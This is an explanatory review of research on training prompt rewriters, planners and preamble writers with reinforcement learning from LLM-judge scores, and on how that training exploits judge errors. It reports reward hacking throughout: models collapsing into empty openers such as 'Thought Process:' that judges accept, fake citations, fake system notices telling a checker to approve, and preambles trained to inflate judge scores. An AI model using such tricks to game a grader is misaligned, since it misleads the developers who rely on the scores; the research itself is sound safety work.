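# Prompt rewriters, retrievers and planners trained on the scores of LLM judges, and how they exploit judge errors

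## How components ahead of a judged answer are trained

A language model continues the text it receives, so the wording of that text strongly affects what it writes. Many AI systems therefore put a smaller *upstream component* ahead of the *downstream model*, which writes the final answer. The upstream component may reword the prompt, write a search query, fetch documents or plan a series of steps.

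Developers increasingly train upstream components with reinforcement learning. The component produces different outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often comes from a second language model, the *judge*, which is prompted or trained to grade text. Because judges make mistakes, training may teach the component either to help the downstream model answer well or to exploit the judge's mistakes.

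For example, a user types "how long does cooked rice keep", and a rewriter turns this into "State how many days cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator, and what shortens that time." An answering model receives the new prompt and writes a paragraph. A judge reads the question and the paragraph and returns a score between 0 and 1. Only the rewriter learns from the score. The answering model is *frozen*, meaning that training doesn't change its weights.

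*TAPR* (Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues, 2026) used almost exactly this setup. Its rewriters were two small open models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the frozen answering model was the somewhat larger LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. The reward was the average of scores from two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the answering model itself.

### Why builders train this part, and why they use a judge

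In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before the user's question. They list several practical advantages of this approach. The trained component can be much smaller than the model it serves, so training it takes little compute. The downstream model keeps its abilities because its weights don't change. The same component can later be used with a different model. The method also works on models that outsiders can reach only through an API, the interface through which a company sells access without releasing the weights.

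In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to write advice for commercial ones. Training needs a new answer for every piece of advice it tries, so 200 examples, with 20 passes through them and 8 samples per example each time, require 32,000 calls. They estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars on a frontier model, so they trained the advisor with a cheap answering model and then used it with an expensive one. On a tax-calculation benchmark, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6%. On a translation task where they could also train the answering model itself, direct training worked better, raising a text-similarity score from 31.2 to 42.4, compared with 39.0 for the advisor.

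The tax benchmark needed no judge, because a program can compare two numbers. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) also used no judge. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read another model's mistakes and write one reusable prompt to prevent them. The reward was accuracy on puzzles and planning problems, taken only from benchmarks that came with an automatic checker.

Most questions people ask come with no such checker. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites medical advice and explaining a research area as examples of tasks with no ground truth to check against. The usual method for such tasks is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Rules can also fail on less open-ended tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning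 from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of proofs and of mathematical answers that can be written in many equivalent ways. Savolainen and colleagues turned to judges because exact matching penalizes correct answers for being wordier than the reference.

The *training judge* is the judge whose scores serve as the reward, while a *held-out judge* is used only for evaluation. Because every sample must be graded at every training step, builders use a cheap model as the training judge. Yang and colleagues checked their results with a stronger held-out judge that cost twenty times as much, so they could afford to run it only at intervals.

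### The objective, and how the reward reaches the component

Write q for a question, p for the text that the component produces, a for the downstream answer and R for the judge's score. Training looks for the component π that makes this average as large as possible:

The component π is trained to maximize J(π), the average of the judge's scores R(q, a) over the training questions. For each question q, π produces an output p, and a frozen model uses q and p to generate the answer a, which the judge scores.

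Alazraki and colleagues state the objective in this form. The average is over three random quantities, which are the question, the text the component writes, and the answer the downstream model gives. The component's text p does not appear in R, so it affects the score only by changing which answers are likely.

A judge's score on the final answer can train a rewriter even though the judge never sees the rewrite. The rewriter assigns a probability to each word it writes. After the judge scores the answer, training compares the score with a baseline, roughly the score that was expected. If the score is above the baseline, training adjusts the rewriter's weights to make the same rewrite more probable, and if it is below, less probable. The update is proportional to (R − baseline) × gradient of log π(p | q), where R is the judge's score and π(p | q) is the rewriter's probability of producing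 rewrite p from query q. Training differentiates only this probability, so it needs only text from the answering model and a number from the judge, without access to the internals of either.

Training on a single score is convenient but gives the rewriter very little information, because the score covers a whole rewrite and doesn't show why it went up. Savolainen and colleagues noticed that the score can also be noisy, since an irrelevant prompt sometimes produces a correct answer and a careful one sometimes fails. In longer pipelines, one score has to cover more steps. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a single verdict on the final answer to every step that its planner had taken.

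### GRPO and the KL penalty

Most of the systems named so far get their baseline from *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict the expected score. GRPO drops that network. It samples several outputs for the same input, scores them all and gives each one an *advantage*:

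advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO applies an output's advantage to every word in it, and a clipping rule keeps any single update small. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO uses many samples because it values an output only relative to the others for the same question.

Under this formula, if all outputs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the component learns nothing from that input. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues removed training questions whose result did not depend on the prompt, in some cases up to half the data. If a judge adds the same bonus to every output in a group, subtracting the mean removes the bonus. So scoring easy questions too high and hard ones too low will not by itself mislead the rewriter, provided that the error is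 the same for all rewrites of a question.

The *KL penalty* discourages the trained component from moving far from a reference model, which is usually the component before training. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another. To estimate it, one samples texts from the trained component, subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each text from the trained component's, and averages the differences. The objective becomes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the component closer to the reference. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a model that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit that reward's errors.

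The penalty weight β varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04. Alazraki and colleagues, using a different algorithm, settled on what they describe as a low value, 0.03, because their preambles did not have to read fluently. Singhal and colleagues set it to zero, which is less risky when a program checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues report that the penalty slows training and that recent models trained on rule-based rewards have dropped it, but they warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a judge.

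Because the downstream model is frozen, a limit on the rewriter's KL also limits how far the distribution of answers can move, but it doesn't determine which answers become more or less likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the same result for the KL penalty in general terms.

### What the judge reads

The judge reads only the final answer in the rice example, in the preamble writer and planner examples above, and in *s3* (2025), which trains a searcher to pick documents for a frozen model. Some of these judges are *reference-based*, meaning they also receive the known correct answer and compare the final answer against it. In all of these systems, a judge's error can raise the component's reward only if the component gets the downstream model to write something that triggers the error. Nobody grades the component's own text, so it can be strange.

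In the other arrangement, the judge reads what the component itself wrote. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model at LinkedIn to turn a member's profile into a short job-search query. Their judge was given the profile and the query, but not the jobs that the query would retrieve, and returned a score from 1 to 5. The component can earn a high score directly, with no downstream model in between, and the score does not establish whether the search went well.

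Half of TAPR's reward came from judging the answer against a reference, and half from judging whether the rewritten prompt kept the original meaning and followed good prompting practice. The second half can rise without any change in the answers, and Savolainen and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement in their reward came this way.

### Weights, selection and prompt text

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changing a system's weights with two other ways of pushing it towards a higher score.

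*Selection*, also known as best-of-n, involves no training. The system samples n candidates, has the judge score them and keeps the one with the highest score. In the rice example, it would try several rewrites, generate an answer from each and return the highest-scoring answer. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and the original distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 1.8 nats for 16 candidates.

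*Prompt revision* changes a stored text. An optimizer, usually another language model, reads failures, proposes new instructions and keeps the version with the better score. Anyone can read the revised prompt, which is an advantage over a set of weights. But a short instruction can change behaviour a great deal, so limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit how much behaviour changes. A stored prompt also applies to every later input, so a bad instruction can affect all of them.

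All three methods keep whatever scores higher, so any of them can pick up a judge's errors. Wahi argues against ranking them by danger, because a method that moves far from its starting point may move in directions where the judge is accurate, while one constrained to stay close may find an error nearby.

### Exploitation

To tell whether a higher score means a better system, researchers need a *gold measure*, which is a measure of quality that does not depend on the training judge, such as exact-match accuracy, software tests or blind human ratings. Where none of these exists, they often substitute stronger judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a panel of three frontier models that must all agree on each criterion and whose verdicts are not used in training. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as humans agree with one another,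 so the panel is a good reference, but it can still be wrong.

*Exploitation*, also called reward hacking, is a rise in the judge's score that comes from the judge's errors, while the gold measure falls or stays the same. When answers actually improve, both the judge's score and the gold measure rise.

A judge can be wrong without being exploitable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias term during training. A constant bias cannot grow. It makes every score too high or too low by the same amount, so the judge still ranks every pair of outputs correctly. Yang and colleagues use this as a test, because a fixed bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down but cannot make the gold score fall while the training judge's score climbs.

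Suppose, as an invented example, that the answering model is right half the time, and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones (its *false-positive rate*). The average score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.575. The rewriter then produces two new kinds of rewrite. Rewrite A asks for the facts that settle the question, which raises accuracy to 55%. Rewrite B asks for headings and a confident tone, which corrects no answers but makes the wrong ones look tidy, so the judge accepts 40% of them.

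| Invented example | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 50% | 95% | 20% | 0.575 |
| Rewrite A | 55% | 95% | 20% | 0.6125 |
| Rewrite B | 50% | 95% | 40% | 0.675 |

Training favours B. As long as the judge's false-positive rate stays at 20%, the score equals 0.20 + 0.75 × accuracy, so higher accuracy always means more reward and the judge's leniency does no harm. B raises the false-positive rate, which increases its reward without improving accuracy. A rewrite that left the rate at 20% would need 63% accuracy to earn the same score.

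B also reduces A's advantage in GRPO, which is measured relative to the group's mean score. With these average scores, a group containing A, B and two copies of the original prompt has a mean of 0.609, and A is only 0.003 above it. If a third copy of the original replaces B, A is 0.028 above the mean.

Adding a KL penalty does not increase the share of A-style text either. Suppose the untrained rewriter produces A-style text 10% of the time, B-style text 10% of the time and the original otherwise, and the penalty's weight β is 0.03. The best policy under the penalized objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. B then makes up 71% of the output, and A falls to 9%. The judge's average score rises from 0.589 to 0.649, while accuracy falls from 50.5% to 50.4%.

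## Which judge errors training finds

Judge errors matter in training when they favour one kind of answer over another. Researchers usually look for these errors by adding an irrelevant feature to either the better or the worse of two answers and checking which one the judge picks.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, ran this test on three recent judges, with 500 pairs for each feature. To test authority, for example, they added fabricated citations to the wrong answer only. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge still chose the better answer.

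| Feature | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Layout (equations, step headings) | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Cited authority | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Claimed popularity | 95.4% | 88.4% | 90.2% |

Fake citations did the most damage. With one on the wrong answer, Gemma 4 did about as well as a coin toss.

A judge will sometimes pick the wrong answer from an unaltered pair too, so these figures mix bias with ordinary mistakes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) separate the two by sending each unaltered prompt twice, counting how often the verdict changes by chance, and subtracting that from how often it changes when they add the feature. They compared ordinary LLM judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing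 text. The decision models cost 37 times less than LLM judges from 2026, which makes them attractive as training judges, but they were also more biased. Each of the eight decision models failed at least three of twelve tests. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

Judges have different biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five models and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Some judges also favour their own style. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that read images as well as text tended to score their own outputs higher than other models'. In *Judging the Judges*, this preference varied from model to model.

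### A collapse into empty openers

The preferences above affect a judge's choice between two real answers, but judges can also accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run went wrong. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers. The judge, the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and replied yes or no. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words), while the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

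After training, the researchers gave the model 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94% of them and with "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the responses correct. The run had included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which was evidently too weak to prevent the collapse.

Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten responses that answer nothing, such as a blank space or the word "Solution", to a dozen judges on five sets of questions. Every acceptance is therefore a false positive. LLaMA3-70B accepted 81% of them on average, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Some individual results were much worse. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the solution to 58% of the high-school mathematics problems in the MATH dataset.

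Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models accepted fewer empty responses than the 72B model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. The average false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems, but only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, so solving the question can't be the whole explanation.

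The newest of these models dates from May 2025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested 14 strings of this kind on two newer open models, with mixed results. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost never accepted the other strings. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85%. Neither judge saw the question, which by itself tends to lower acceptance, so these rates are not directly comparable with the older ones.

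### Why a list of flaws is not enough

In the collapsed run, the trained model ended up writing "Thought Process:" almost exclusively, which false-positive rates alone would not have predicted. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a single colon 90.8% of the time and "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time. On a broad set of exam-style questions, it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 70.5% of the time and "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time. The trained model probably settled on "Thought Process:" because language models often start explanations with words like these and rarely reply with a single colon, so training had many more chances to reward the opener.

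Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the rate at which the starting model produces a pattern its *propensity*, and define

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate.

Exposure multiplied by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of times per step that the judge will reward the pattern. They hypothesized that training exploits the pattern with the highest exposure first.

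To test it, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on mathematics problems that have whole-number answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct. The 14 patterns, none of which contained a solution, included the lone brace, "Thought process:", the single word "True", an assurance that the answer was correct, and a fake system notice instructing the checker to approve. The researchers measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems.

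To control propensity, they fine-tuned the model before the reinforcement learning. They used 2,000 of its own correct answers and replaced some of them with the patterns, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They varied these rates across three versions of the model, so that every pattern appeared once at each rate. They could then run the same judge, with the same flaws, against models that differed in how often they produced each pattern.

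Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, the three versions and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy. Another nine tested three more judges on the hard problems, and the last three were controls with nothing planted. Each run lasted 300 steps, and each step used 256 responses, eight to each of 32 problems. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test responses that showed the pattern, were wrong and were approved by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks.

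In all twelve runs where exploitation occurred, training first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by the propensity. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two, including one run where it had both. In the other five runs, it had neither.

The false-positive rate alone still helped predict whether training would exploit a pattern at all. Over the 24 runs with the four main judges, its AUC was 0.937, compared with 0.974 for exposure. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher on the predictor than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Exposure's advantage was clearer in predicting which flaw came first.

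### An exposure calculation

In the main runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which is a lot. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two patterns each, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples in total. In one of them, the patterns were the brace and "Thought process:", and the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After fine-tuning, the model wrote the brace in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems. The opener appeared in 0.66% of responses, and the judge accepted it on 86%. With 256 responses per step, the expected numbers of rewarded responses were:

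- brace: 256 × 0.0246 × 0.69 ≈ 4.3 per step
- "Thought process:": 256 × 0.0066 × 0.86 ≈ 1.5 per step

The judge was more lenient towards the opener, but the brace would earn almost three times as many rewards, and training exploited it first, at step 40.

The researchers had also predicted that exploitation would begin at step 62 in this run, with a 90% range from 33 to 117. They based this on the main runs, where the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as if a pattern had to be rewarded a roughly fixed number of times before its use rose sharply.

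Another two-pattern run tested the opposite imbalance. The model wrote a fake system notice in 1.87% of responses and an unsupported claim of correctness in 1.40%, but the judge accepted the claim three times as often, and the model learned to exploit the claim first. In all six of these runs, exposure predicted the right pattern, and exploitation began within the predicted range.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In the brace run, "Thought process:" crossed the threshold ten steps after the brace and had replaced it by the end. This happened because GRPO compares each response's score with its group's average. When nearly every response in a group is a brace, that average approaches the brace's acceptance rate, so another brace earns almost no advantage. A pattern that the judge accepts more often still earns one, as long as the model keeps producing it. In every run where a second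 pattern followed the first, the second had the higher false-positive rate.

### Why exploitation needs hard prompts

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times in eight attempts, showed any. Patterns in the easy runs didn't spread even when their exposure was as high as 9.4 rewarded responses per step, more than twice that of the brace above.

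The difference follows largely from the way GRPO scales rewards. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, and that an accepted response scores 1 and a rejected one 0. The group's mean is then q. Its standard deviation, computed with the usual small-sample correction (dividing by seven instead of eight), is √(8q(1 − q)/7). An accepted response lies 1 − q above the mean, so its advantage is

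(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each of the six gets 0.54. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

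That counts only the accepted exploits. The judge rejects some as well, and rejected responses receive a negative advantage. On average, a pattern's advantage is proportional to

(false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the model's responses in general. Take a pattern with a false-positive rate of 69%. With q at 22%, the expression equals 1.13, and with q at 65% it is 0.08. On hard problems, the pattern does far better than an honest attempt. On easy ones, an honest attempt earns nearly as much, so training has little reason to abandon it.

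This also explains a failed prediction. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern outright and see which would replace it. Exposure correctly predicted the replacement in three. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system notice, which never spread. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the model's responses overall, so the notice had hardly any advantage. When the researchers combined propensity with the average advantage instead of the false-positive rate alone, the AUC over the 24 runs rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

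The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of difficulty. Still, the arithmetic is a good reason to think difficulty accounts for most of the gap.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns because their model almost never produced them on its own. Of 174,760 responses sampled before planting, only 19 fitted one of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the expected number of rewards would have been 256 × 19 / 174,760, or about 0.03 per step. Among the patterns that training exploited in the main runs, the lowest expected number was 1.92 per step, about 70 times higher. The three control runs, with nothing planted, showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

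The experiment is therefore good evidence about which available flaw training will exploit first, but weak evidence about how often flaws become available in ordinary training. It also used only one small model on one kind of problem. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw began from an ordinary pretrained model, so planting isn't always necessary, but a single failed run is little evidence of how often this happens.

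Some false positives don't need to be planted, because the model constantly produces ordinary wrong answers that look right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied these by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K. A judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct.

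At the start of training, about 78% of the smaller model's sampled solutions were wrong, and the weakest Qwen judge accepted 45% of these. Each training step used 64 solutions, so early in training the judge would have accepted roughly 64 × 0.78 × 0.45 ≈ 22 wrong solutions per step. That is five times the figure for the planted brace, from a quarter as many responses. The comparison is loose because Wang used a graded reward and "wrong answers" is a much broader category than "a lone brace".

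Wang trained 12 combinations of model and judge. In none of them did average accuracy on 200 held-out problems rise by more than 4 percentage points at any check. The judge's acceptance of the same answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. These are some of the results for the smaller model, before training and after 150 steps:

| Source of reward | Judge's acceptance | Accuracy |
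|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Correct answers (no judge) | not applicable | 33% → 32% |

The last row comes from a control in which Wang kept the training recipe but rewarded correct answers directly. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the recipe could improve that model, but the judge's reward did not. For the smaller model, a more careful measurement on 500 problems found a gain of 2.2 points, with an interval that includes zero, so the judge can't be assumed to be why that model failed to improve. Accuracy fell steeply under the weaker judges but not in the control, so those falls can be attributed to the judges.

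The exploits in these runs were ordinary mistakes rather than strange strings. Of 220 accepted answers that the automatic check had marked as wrong, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. In one, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest Qwen judge accepted the answer. The familiar preference for longer answers played no visible part, since in nearly all combinations the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected.

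### Does the judge matter, or the gap between judge and model?

The table suggests that judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training were exploited less deeply. Wang measured this ability by the judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. He measured the depth of exploitation as the rise in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by late in training, divided by the share it originally rejected. For instance, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 86% late in training, which gives a depth of (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265), or about 0.81.

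Judges that discriminated better tended to be exploited less. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Judge size predicted depth less well. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different families, ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same model.

Wang's tests went against a competing explanation, that exploitation depends on how far the judge's capability exceeds that of the model it grades, which would make a mediocre judge safe enough with a very weak model. Wang defined the gap as the logit of the judge's AUC minus the logit of the model's accuracy, where the logit of p is ln(p/(1 − p)), and chose two pairs of model-judge combinations in advance. In the first pair, the smaller model with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 2.40, and the larger model with the 7-billion-parameter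 judge had a gap of 1.49. If a larger gap were protective, exploitation should have come later in the first combination, but it reached the halfway mark at about step 26 there, compared with step 90 in the second. The other pair also went against the explanation.

The 12 combinations together cannot separate the explanations, although two pairs are suggestive. Wang trained only two models, so the gap is always the judge's logit AUC minus one of two constants, and the two measures largely rise and fall together. The gap's correlation with depth was −0.30. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so it just reaches no difference. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the combinations share judges and models and are therefore not independent. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as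 that model did, so judges clearly weaker than the model remain almost untested.

### What changes for an upstream component

These studies all train the model that writes the answer. Applying their findings to a rewriter or a planner is an inference, and the main difference is in how likely the trained model is to exploit the judge's errors.

When a judge reads only the final answer, the upstream component can still change how often a pattern appears there. A single instruction can do this at once, without the downstream model having to learn the pattern gradually. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that edited a stored prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of keywords that the judge scored highly. A trained preamble writer, like that of Alazraki and colleagues, has the same kind of control over the downstream model's answers.

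So propensity should be averaged over the texts the component might write. Each text contributes the probability that the downstream answer shows the pattern given that text, weighted by how often the component writes it. Exposure is this average multiplied by the false-positive rate.

Suppose a downstream model adds a made-up citation to 0.1% of its answers. One rewrite in a hundred asks it to support its answer with a reference, and 90% of its answers to those rewrites contain a made-up citation. The average propensity is then 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1%. If all answers with made-up citations are wrong and the judge accepts half of them, 256 answers per step yield about 1.3 rewarded exploits. Someone who tested the downstream model without the rewriter would have predicted 0.13. If training then teaches the rewriter to always ask for a reference, 90% of answers will contain made-up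 citations.

The average doesn't show how unevenly the pattern is distributed across rewrites, which matters for training the component. Another rewriter whose every output leads to a made-up citation 1% of the time would have the same exposure. But none of its rewrites would be better than any other at producing citations, so apart from random noise, training would have nothing to reinforce. In the first case, a single sentence separates the rewrites that earn the extra reward from those that don't, and GRPO can make that sentence more common. An audit should therefore record the pattern's rate for each rewrite as well as the overall average.

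A component that works through a frozen model can also be unable to exploit some judge errors. A retriever that only chooses documents would struggle to make the downstream model answer with a lone brace, even if the judge scored that answer highly, but it could easily choose documents full of citations. The patterns worth checking therefore depend on what the component can get the downstream model to do. Where the judge reads the component's own text, as with the job-search queries at LinkedIn, the original formula applies without averaging.

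Measuring propensity takes more care for upstream components, because a rare instruction may have a large effect. Lyu and colleagues needed 4,000 samples per model and problem set to find every pattern that could win. If a rewriter produces an instruction once in 10,000 outputs, 4,000 samples would probably miss it, even if it triggered the judge's error every time.

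## Preamble writers trained on judge scores

An upstream component can learn to exploit a judge even if the judge never reads the component's text. The most direct evidence comes from Alazraki and colleagues, who trained small models to write preambles for frozen models. The judge's scores for the frozen models' answers rose, but checks using answer keys and human raters found no sign that the answers had improved.

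The researchers were trying to inflate the scores, and they present the method as an attack on LLM judges. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can inflate scores, but not how often that happens by accident. However, the reward was only the judge's score for the final answer, which a developer hoping for better answers would also use.

### The pipelines

The generator received each question with a fixed instruction and wrote a preamble of up to 512 tokens. A frozen model then read the preamble and the question and wrote an answer. The judge, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter Command R+, read the question and the answer, wrote a critique and gave a score from 1 to 10.

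Alazraki and colleagues instructed the generator to advise a student on how to earn a high mark, but not to answer the question. They added this ban because the generator tended to answer the question in early trials. *GPS* (2025) describes a similar problem in another trained prompt writer, which put answers into its prompts until the developers added a second model to check for them. A leaked answer may well be correct, so leaking doesn't necessarily exploit a judge, but the reward no longer measures how good the instructions are.

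The researchers trained three generators. Two were copies of Command R7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. One wrote preambles for another copy of Command R7B, and the other wrote them for the 35-billion-parameter Command R. The third generator, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote preambles for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers tuned the training settings only on the pipeline in which Command R7B wrote the answers, and reused them for the other two.

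The training questions came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 single questions on many topics. The test was MT-Bench, which has 160 questions, 20 in each of eight subjects. Half of the questions are follow-ups that ask the model to adjust its previous answer. The longest training run needed at most 128,000 calls to the judge and cost about $500, which almost any developer could afford.

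### The contrastive loss

Alazraki and colleagues adapted a method called Contrastive Policy Gradient, which compares two preambles for the same question. Unlike PPO, it needs no extra network to predict scores. Call the preambles p and p′ and the resulting answers c and c′. For each preamble, define

d(p) = ln [π(p | i, q) / π_ref(p | i, q)],

where i is the fixed instruction, q is the question, π is the generator being trained and π_ref is the same model before training. If training has made a preamble more likely, d is positive, and if it has made it less likely, d is negative. The loss for the pair is

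loss = (R(q, c) − R(q, c′) − β × [d(p) − d(p′)])².

The difference R(q, c) − R(q, c′) is how many more points the judge gives the answer written with p than the one written with p′. Any bonus the judge gives both answers cancels out, as in GRPO. The bracket, d(p) − d(p′), measures how far training has shifted the generator towards p and away from p′. The weight β converts that shift into points, and the loss is zero when the result equals the difference in score.

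Suppose the answers score 8 and 6. Before training, both values of d are zero, so the loss is (8 − 6)² = 4. Training reduces it by making p more likely relative to p′, until β × [d(p) − d(p′)] equals 2. If the two answers score the same, reducing the loss moves the preambles' relative probabilities back towards what they were before training, which is how the loss includes a KL penalty.

The researchers set β to 0.03, which makes the penalty very weak. A one-point difference in score then calls for a shift of 1/0.03 ≈ 33 nats, which would make p about 3 × 10¹⁴ times as likely relative to p′ as it was at the start. The researchers used validation scores to decide when to stop training, so the generators may not have moved that far. Because the scores span nine points, a weight of 0.03 allows as much movement as a weight of about 0.003 would if the scores ran from 0 to 1.

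To get varied preambles, the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 4.0 during training, compared with 0.5 in the tests. A higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely words more often, and 4.0 is extremely high. It probably helped the generators find unusual preambles that the judge scored highly.

### The gains in score

Alazraki and colleagues compared the preambles with five older ways of inflating a score, all of which edit an answer that the model has already written:

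- *Verbosity* makes the answer longer without adding information.
- *Bandwagon* adds a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people would give the answer the top rating.
- *Authority* adds a citation to an invented book.
- *Refinement* shows the judge the original answer, a request to polish it and the polished version.
- *Universal phrase* adds four fixed words that earlier researchers had found by searching for whatever raised a judge's score.

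The table gives the average MT-Bench scores from Command R+ over five runs.

| Method | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.29 | 7.83 | 8.06 |
| Verbosity | 7.31 | 7.86 | 7.89 |
| Bandwagon | 7.32 | 7.85 | 8.02 |
| Authority | 7.40 | 7.91 | 8.00 |
| Refinement | 7.61 | 7.95 | 8.13 |
| Universal phrase | 7.41 | 7.92 | 8.17 |
| Trained preambles | 7.93 | 8.18 | 8.22 |

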